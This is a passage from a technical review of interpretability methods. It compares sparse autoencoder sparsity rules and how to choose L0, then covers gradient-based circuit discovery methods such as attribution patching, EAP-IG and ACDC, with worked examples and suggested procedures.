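It balances closeness to the scores against the penalty $R$. We can work out the answer by hand for three choices of $R$.

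- If $R$ is the L1 norm, each score falls by $\lambda$ and stops at zero, so $v_i = \max(u_i - \lambda, 0)$. This is a ReLU with a shift, the same soft thresholding that causes shrinkage.
- If $R$ is the number of non-zero entries, keeping a positive score costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $u_i^2/2$. It pays to keep the score, unchanged, when $u_i > \sqrt{2\lambda}$. This is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
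- If $R$ forbids more than $k$ non-zero entries and otherwise costs nothing, the cheapest scores to drop are the smallest ones. This is TopK.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, scores of 1.2 and 0.9 become 0.7 and 0.4 under an L1 penalty, but 1.2 and 0 under a penalty on the number of active latents. The argument for TopK also applies to BatchTopK, with a limit of $n \times k$ active latents across the whole batch. A JumpReLU SAE with separate thresholds corresponds to using a different penalty, $\theta_i^2/2$, for each active latent.

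A hard SAE does not always find the best subset of latents. Zhu and colleagues explain that the encoder corresponds to one step of an iterative algorithm that starts with every strength at zero. One step is enough if the directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that the dictionary contains $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and that the activation is $d_1 + 0.9\,d_2 = (1, 0.9)$. The scores are 1, 0.9 and 1.34, so TopK with $k = 2$ keeps $d_3$ and $d_1$ and misses $d_2$. A trained encoder has its own weights and can correct some of these mistakes, but O'Neill and colleagues prove that it cannot correct all of them.

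The rules also don't allow negative strengths, so a concept with two poles, such as male and female, needs two latents. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, so that one latent can cover both poles.

### Why an exact count can still favor the wrong features

Suppose two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each have length 1 and always occur together at strength 1. An SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly with two latents, one for each feature, or with one latent that points in the direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and has strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

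| Dictionary | L1 cost | L0 cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate latents | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent | 1.41 | 1 |

Merging two features that always occur together into one latent lowers the L1 penalty, and it lowers the exact count of active latents by a wider margin. Replacing L1 with the count it approximates therefore strengthens the incentive to merge. In the terms used earlier, this is a wrong objective. The data can't distinguish two features that always occur together from a single feature, but the language model may use them separately, and they may occur separately on new inputs.

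The features need not always occur together. Let $f_1$ stand for "animal" and $f_2$ for "dog", so that $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$. The correct dictionary uses one latent for an animal that isn't a dog and two for a dog. A dictionary with directions $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ uses only one latent in either case and still reconstructs both. Its "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, so it would miss them if someone used it as an animal detector. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

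A hard limit slightly changes the incentive for absorption. If TopK allows two active latents and the input contains only these two features, absorption doesn't help, because using fewer latents than the limit has no benefit. Absorption helps when the input contains more features than the limit can accommodate, so the pressure toward absorption depends on how tight the limit is.

### Setting L0 too low

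Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied tight limits in toy models where they knew the true features. The main model has 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations between them. On average 11 features are present at once, so the true L0 is 11. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

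The trained SAE's wrong directions gave a lower reconstruction error than the true features, so gradient descent had not simply failed to find the true dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features and limited it to 5 active latents, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The true dictionary recovers nothing of a feature left out by the limit, whereas a mixed latent recovers some of it. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained one.

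A smaller toy model shows the mixing more clearly. It has five features, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. One of them, $f_0$, correlates with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK permits fractions). The latents for the other four features each gained a component of $f_0$, which was negative when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely appear together.

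They also proved that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum when the limit is too tight. The theorem covers TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, no biases, and an encoder that reuses the decoder's directions. Take an input where features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ made the cut. Now tilt that latent slightly toward the missing feature:

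$$d_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}} .$$

The error on this input falls from $m_j^2$ to $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1 + \varepsilon^2)$, a drop of about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On inputs where feature $j$ is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt raises the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error. If $m_i = 1$, $m_j = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error on the first kind of input falls from 0.64 to 0.485, while the error on an input that contains only feature $i$ rises from 0 to 0.0099.

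The theorem doesn't explain all the experimental results. It predicts a positive tilt for any two features that sometimes occur together, even if they are statistically independent. The trained SAEs did not mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. Those SAEs had biases, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing probably helps only when the features are correlated.

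Having too few latents causes similar mixing, which researchers call *feature hedging*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model. The best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained pieces of features that had no latent of their own. A suitable L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width. Language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging is likely at every L0.

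### Choosing L0 without knowing the true features

If many latents each pick up a piece of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. Two perpendicular directions that both take on a component of 0.3 along a shared third feature end up with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this into a check. For an SAE with $h$ latents, they compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions,

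$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| ,$$

and look for the L0 at which it is lowest. In the 50-feature model the minimum was at the true L0 of 11, for BatchTopK and broadly for JumpReLU as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the similarity climbed steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. Performance on *sparse probing*, which tests how well a classifier can predict a labelled property from only a few latents, peaked around the same L0. The two measures have little in common, so their agreement is decent evidence that something goes wrong below that point. Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed have an L0 under 100.

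The check is better at ruling out values of L0 that are too low than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a long range of L0 above the steep part, and its minimum lay in that range. The check also can't detect every kind of merging. If $f_1$ always occurs with $f_2$, and $f_3$ with $f_4$, the merged directions $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_3 + f_4$ are perpendicular and pass the check.

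The best L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, the latents of a BatchTopK SAE seemed to fall into two groups, some cleaner than at 200 and some more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK in sparse probing at high L0. In the toy model, a wide range of JumpReLU coefficients also led to an L0 close to the true one.

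An L0 that is too high is easier to correct during training than one that is too low. In the 50-feature model, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. Anyone who varies L0 during training should therefore start above the target and move down.

### Comparing the rules where the true features are known

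Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated and form a hierarchy in which specific features occur only alongside general ones. About 34 features are present at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. During training, a controller adjusts the penalty of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs until they reach the desired L0, which makes the comparison fair and removes most of the tuning work.

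The test includes *Matryoshka* SAEs, which change the loss rather than the selection rule. Their latents are divided into nested groups (the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096), and each group must reconstruct the activation on its own. General features tend to end up in the small groups, which works against absorption. If the smallest group contains a latent for "animal" but none for "dog", the "animal" latent has to be active on dogs too. The drawback is hedging, where a latent mixes in part of a related feature. If dogs and other animals are equally common, the best single direction for the earlier example (ignoring biases) is $0.85 f_1 + 0.53 f_2$, so the "animal" latent would contain a good deal of "dog".

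Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and used F1 to score how well the latent's activity detected that feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Supervised probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations, reached an F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features.

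Some of that gap exists because the probes had labels and each had a cut-off tuned to maximise its F1. But the result shows that the activations contained the information. Every feature in this test is a direction in activation space, as SAEs assume, so the errors can't come from a mismatch between SAEs and how real networks represent things.

Selecting latents more thoroughly didn't help. A *Matching Pursuit* SAE picks the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. It had the best reconstructions of all the SAEs, but its F1 and directions were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its directions got worse, evidently because the better search made use of accidental overlaps between features.

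Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied how much a feature's strength fluctuates from one occurrence to the next, up to a standard deviation of 10 for features with an average strength of 4 to 5. At the high end of this range, SAEs trained with the old L1 penalty recovered feature directions better than any other kind, although every SAE became worse at detecting when a feature was present. The researchers don't know why. In a separate test with a deeper hierarchy, L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure.

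Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The features occurred independently, with an average of 20 present at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, while explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

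The correct L0 was therefore not enough here, although it was enough in the 50-feature model, where the features were perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter constraint, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That may be right, but TopK uses the same number of active latents for every input, while the number of features present varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5. In principle, BatchTopK suits this task better.

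### Why the two rankings disagree

Matryoshka SAEs rank first in SynthSAEBench, but Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs did far better. The results differ partly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK in SynthSAEBench. The data are also very different, and only SynthSAEBench's contain the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs suit. By SynthSAEBench's rule of thumb, the largest overlap between a feature and any other grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, which makes it about 2.5 times as large in Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional data as in SynthSAEBench's.

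But the data can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks first in one study and last in the other on the same data, which leaves the training recipe and the measure as possible explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for artificial data and gave Matryoshka a modified auxiliary loss to reduce its many dead latents at low L0, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. To measure direction, SynthSAEBench pairs latents and features one to one, while the average in the table lets several features share a latent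 and counts features that the SAE had no room for. Neither study separates these explanations, so we can't treat either ranking as a property of the rules themselves.

### Comparing the rules on real language models

On real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with random parts could pass them. In a *frozen decoder* SAE, the decoder directions stay fixed at random values. In a *soft-frozen* one, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial values. In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder weights stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

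| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one on this test. It did nearly as well on *automated interpretability* (0.88 against 0.90), where one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active.

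These baselines are less random than they sound. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts that component to 0.31, and the scores fell only modestly, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across three layers of two models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better one-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Training evidently helps, but a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

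Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK SAEs were competitive too, and concluded that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because if the tests can barely distinguish trained directions from random ones, they would probably also miss a real advantage in TopK's directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that an SAE can also score well while splitting one feature across several latents.

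In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Chanin reran each measure on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, compared the scores with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

Two measures did badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a deliberately biased classifier and checks how far ablating a few latents removes the bias. *Targeted probe perturbation* checks whether ablating latents harms the classifier for one category and spares the others. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell during training, as though training made the SAEs worse. At its usual setting of 10 latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With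 500 latents, its scores had a rank correlation of $-0.64$ with the quality of the directions.

Sparse probing was more reliable, but how reliable depends on the version. With the original 5 datasets and one latent, two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the table of frozen SAEs, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029. Those scores are averages over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the difference is still about the size of the noise. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and lowers the threshold to 0.004. It was the most reliable measure in the audit. The evidence for an L0 of about 200 on Gemma and Llama is more credible because it comes from the same large set of probing tasks.

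Even sae-probes was unreliable for detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error gives by far the most stable comparisons, but when L0 is too low, wrong directions give lower error than correct ones.

### A procedure

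1. If the property of interest has a name and labelled examples exist, train a supervised probe first. An SAE is more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.
2. Fix the model, the layer and the number of latents, then train BatchTopK SAEs over a wide range of L0. For a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, 25 to 800 would be reasonable. BatchTopK suits this step because $k$ sets L0 directly. A different layer or width needs a new sweep.
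3. Plot the average similarity between decoder directions against L0, and discard every setting on the steep rise at the low end.
4. Choose among the remaining settings with sae-probes, using several training runs for each. Without suitable labelled data, take an L0 just above the steep rise. Don't use reconstruction error to choose L0.
5. Compare rules near that L0, with equal effort spent on tuning each. JumpReLU is the safer choice if the right L0 remains uncertain, since it tolerates a high setting better. Matryoshka is worth trying when broad categories matter, and plain TopK belongs in the comparison because of its results on artificial data. Ignore differences smaller than the variation between runs.
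6. Train the frozen versions of the chosen SAE and report the gap on each measure separately.
7. Check the individual latents that a conclusion depends on. Use labelled inputs where the feature occurs alone, where it occurs with features that usually accompany it, and where a more specific feature is also present. If two features never occur apart in the training data, no choice of rule or L0 will separate them, and the remedy is to add data in which they do.

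## Ranking components by gradients instead of removing them

Removing a component, which changes its mask $m$ from 1 to 0, is the most direct test of whether a model needs it for a task. Researchers usually replace the component's output with the one it produces on a *corrupted* input, which differs from the original in one relevant detail. They call this *activation patching*. Each test needs its own run of the model, so testing all 32,491 connections between GPT-2 small's components on 100 inputs takes more than 3 million runs.

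*Attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects at once from gradients. It measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each mask and assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate until the mask reaches 0.

### The slope at a single point

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to connections, or *edges*, and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). Suppose component $u$ passes its output $a_u$ to a later component $v$, and that $\tilde a_u$ is the same output on the corrupted input. The score of the edge is

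$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (\tilde a_u - a_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L ,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input, on the original text. This is the change in loss that removal would cause if the loss were a straight line in $m$. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so every edge into $v$ shares the same gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give the scores of all the edges, and EAP keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

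The loss is not linear in the mask, however. Suppose the output depends on one mask as $\text{sigmoid}(10(m - 0.5))$, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The output is 0.993 at $m = 1$ and 0.007 at $m = 0$, so removing the component lowers it by 0.99. But the slope at $m = 1$ is only 0.07, so EAP would rank this component near the bottom. EAP can also overestimate an effect. If the output is $m^3$, removal lowers it by 1, but the slope at $m = 1$ predicts a drop of 3.

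EAP gives no information with some losses. One common example is the KL divergence between the outputs of the patched and unpatched models, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and so is every EAP score. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures, such as the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.

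### Averaging slopes along the path

The total change in a smooth function equals its average slope over the interval:

$$F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(m)\, dm .$$

*Integrated gradients* approximates this average by measuring the slope at several points. For the S-shaped curve, the slopes at $m = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$ are 0.45, 1.97, 1.97, 0.45 and 0.07. Their average is 0.98, close to the true value of 0.99. Using only $m = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ gives 1.28, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of steps.

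Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. Following each edge's own path would again need separate runs for every edge. They blend the two inputs instead, and use the blend for all edges at once:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (\tilde a_u - a_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right) .$$

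Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) of the original and corrupted inputs. With $K = 5$ the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because its gradient is no longer zero on blended inputs.

But the guarantee for a single mask doesn't apply to EAP-IG. Changing the input changes every component, so the average slope no longer equals the effect of removing one edge while leaving everything else intact.

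### Two components that can replace each other

Suppose the output is $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$, so that either of two components is enough.

| $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both components changes the output completely, but removing only one has no effect. In the intact model both slopes are zero, and they stay at zero as $m_1$ goes from 1 to 0 if $m_2$ remains at 1. EAP, single-mask integrated gradients and actual removal one at a time therefore all give both components a score of zero. The error comes from the objective, which measures each component's effect alone, rather than from the approximation.

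EAP-IG can detect them because its joint path lowers both masks together. As the masks fall from 1 to 0, the slope for each is 0 until they reach 0.5 and 1 after that, so each component's average is 0.5. That is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing one component, but it is a better guide to whether the component belongs in the explanation.

This may partly explain why, surprisingly, a simpler method did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks in Hanna and colleagues' tests. The simpler method averages only two gradients, one on the original input and one on the corrupted input. It gives 0.5 to each component of the redundant pair, but it fails as badly as EAP on the S-shaped curve because both ends are flat. Its success on the five tasks suggests that curves flat at both ends were not EAP's main problem there.

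### Removing edges one at a time

*Automatic Circuit Discovery* (ACDC) uses actual removals and doesn't put edges back once it has decided to drop them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full network $G$ and work backwards from the output. At each component they try removing every incoming edge in turn. If $H$ is the network that remains so far, an edge goes permanently when

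$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

For the redundant pair, ACDC removes whichever component it tests first, because the other can still perform the task. It then keeps the other, which is now essential. The resulting circuit works, but which component it contains depends only on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and they report one experiment in which the order affected the results.

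ACDC applies the threshold $\tau$ to the increase in divergence at each step, not to the total. Suppose removing each of 20 edges adds 0.04 to the divergence. With $\tau = 0.03$, ACDC keeps all of them, and with $\tau = 0.05$, it removes all of them, for a total divergence of 0.8. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. On this task, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33, while a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2.

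Thresholds also affect which kinds of component survive. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob handed the keys to" and should continue with "Ann". Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely. ACDC never found these negative heads when it maximised the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that earlier manual work had not identified.

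Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how much the choice of edges can vary. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but this is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because each circuit's distinctive edges also helped on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits also varied between repeated runs on the same kind of token.

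Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a stable circuit, but it can fail when redundancy is high. If three edges are interchangeable and each appears in a third of the runs, this rule drops all three.

### How closely the scores match real removals

On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of patching the same edges. The scores explained only 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$), a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are, but the weak correlation is enough to produce that slope. A least-squares slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and 0.531 divided by 0.52 is about 1, so the two sets of values had nearly the same spread. Edges with extreme scores tended to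 have real effects that were less extreme, as they would with any noisy measure. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues also traced the path from the original to the corrupted value and found that the effect levelled off, as in the $m^3$ example.

EAP-IG approximates real patching better than EAP does in some respects. Across Hanna and colleagues' six tasks on GPT-2 small, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, higher than EAP's on every task. However, its average error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with real patching than EAP's did. Its ranking was more accurate only for roughly the top 50 edges, but those matter more because most edges have almost no effect and their order is irrelevant.

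Misranking a single edge can make a circuit fail. On subject–verb agreement, EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which almost everything else depends on. EAP's circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this mistake.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching in 14 model-task combinations, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of real effects. One attention head in GPT-2, known to detect repeated names in the IOI task, had the 7th largest real effect but ranked 27th under attribution patching, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

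They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the component's own activation function. Corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse. Their own correction adds half the curvature to the slope. For the S-shaped curve, this raises the predicted drop from 0.07 to 0.39, still far from 0.99. A large ratio of the curvature term to the slope term (here about 5) is also a warning that the estimate may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors over 50%. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had such errors. For the redundant pair, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the correction changes nothing.

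Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients along each head's own path, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For IOI on GPT-2, ten steps cut the error from 18% to 3%. For factual recall on Pythia-410M, ten steps cut it only from 69% to 64%. For IOI on Pythia-410M, 35 steps did no better than ten. Either the output changes very abruptly along those paths, or something besides the gradient approximation contributes to the measured error.

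### Recovering circuits despite poor estimates

Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP could find circuits that people had worked out by hand. For each method, they varied the cut-off and plotted the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though ACDC actually removes edges.

One reason is that this test depends only on the ranking, and a rough estimate can separate a few strong edges from thousands of negligible ones. In the IOI task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. EAP also ranks by absolute value, so it can keep the negative heads that ACDC discards. ACDC also makes errors. When Conmy and colleagues switched it from KL divergence to the task's own measure, its score on the Greater-Than task, which involves continuing "from 1741 to 17" with a later year, fell from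 0.85 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

The circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the manual IOI circuit's components reproduced none of the model's performance.

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid that standard. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1 on average. They also test one model they trained to contain a known circuit, where the score is the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The table shows some of the results.

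| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

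Real patching scored best on GPT-2 and did badly elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is slow, which forced them to use fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Noise from a small sample should pull the known-circuit score towards 0.5, so the score of 0.28 may reflect a systematic problem. But random scores reached only 0.44, so chance differences are evidently large too.

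They conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best overall. Its lead over plain EAP on faithfulness is narrow. EAP did as well or better in 7 of 11 combinations of model and task, and would have the better average if IOI on Qwen-2.5 were excluded. The choice of replacement values made a bigger difference. On GPT-2, EAP's distance from perfect faithfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used average activations instead of corrupted inputs, partly because the evaluation itself used corrupted inputs. The comparison also included jointly trained masks, which did about as well as EAP-IG on IOI, but it did not include ACDC.

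*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits found by ACDC and EAP-IG repeat the model's mistakes. For IOI on GPT-2, with averages as replacement values, ACDC's 402-edge circuit agreed with the model on 97% of the prompts the model got right and 12% of those it got wrong. EAP-IG's circuit reached 99% and 42%, but it had 6,498 edges, so its size may explain the difference. Both methods used KL divergence from the model's full output, which counts wrong answers as well as right ones.

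### How many components to remove for real

Gradient scores are most useful for deciding which removals to try. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used gradients to pick promising attention heads outside the manual IOI circuit, then tested them by switching them fully on or off. Adding 63 of 3,574 candidate combinations of head and token position raised agreement on the model's mistakes from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) rank the contributions to an attention weight by integrated gradients, then remove them one by one and recompute the weight each time. Their circuits are much smaller than those of an earlier version that relied on a linear approximation, but they also changed how they define the candidates.

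For screening, EAP-IG with five blended inputs is a sensible default. The corrupted inputs should be the same as in the later removals, and the ranking should use the absolute values of the scores. Plain EAP is good enough for a first pass if the loss is not KL divergence. Screening may be unnecessary in a small model such as GPT-2 small, which has only 144 attention heads, because one can remove each head in turn.

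Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, provide the best evidence on how to divide a limited number of removals. They estimated the effects of individual neurons in models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, using 256 real removals per layer. They sorted the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores and drew a small pilot sample evenly from the groups. They used the median error in the pilot to correct the estimate for every untested neuron, and spent the remaining removals on the neurons with the highest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the highest-scoring neurons. Pilots of 32 or 64 neurons did better than pilots of 16, and pilots of 128 gave no consistent further gain.

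The pilot should include low-ranked neurons, because the error rose in eight of nine settings when the researchers calculated the correction from the top-scoring neurons instead. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the pilot mainly improves the estimates of smaller ones. No fixed number of removals guarantees accuracy. When the researchers checked neurons from the highest-ranked down, they needed 32 removals per layer to bring the error below 1% on subject–verb agreement, and 5,664 on factual recall.

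A reasonable starting point for a large layer is therefore 256 removals, with 64 spread evenly over the eight groups and 192 among the top-ranked components. The checks of top-ranked components should cover at least twice as many components as the circuit will keep. A cut-off of 20, the size of the circuit in that test, would have excluded the GPT-2 head that ranked 27th, but a check of the top 40 would have included it. If any low-ranked component in the pilot has a larger effect than the weakest one in the circuit, the screening has failed and needs more checks or a better score.

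The pilot tests 64 components, 56 of them from the lower seven groups. Even if it finds that none of those 56 matters, up to about 5% of the components in those groups could still matter (at 95% confidence). In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that is about 650 neurons. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 checks.

None of these checks can find redundant components, because each removes one component at a time. A better test is to remove all the rejected components together. If the output changes far more than their separate effects would suggest, some of them can probably substitute for each other. This test should come before any pruning. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, but EAP may already have discarded both members of a redundant pair. Running ACDC on the rejected components in several orders, with the rest of the circuit in place, will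 usually recover one member of the pair per run. Researchers who want to know which components *can* do the job should keep every one that survives at least one run. One run is enough to find a single compact circuit, as long as researchers don't treat the components it leaves out as irrelevant.

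## Learning a circuit with soft masks

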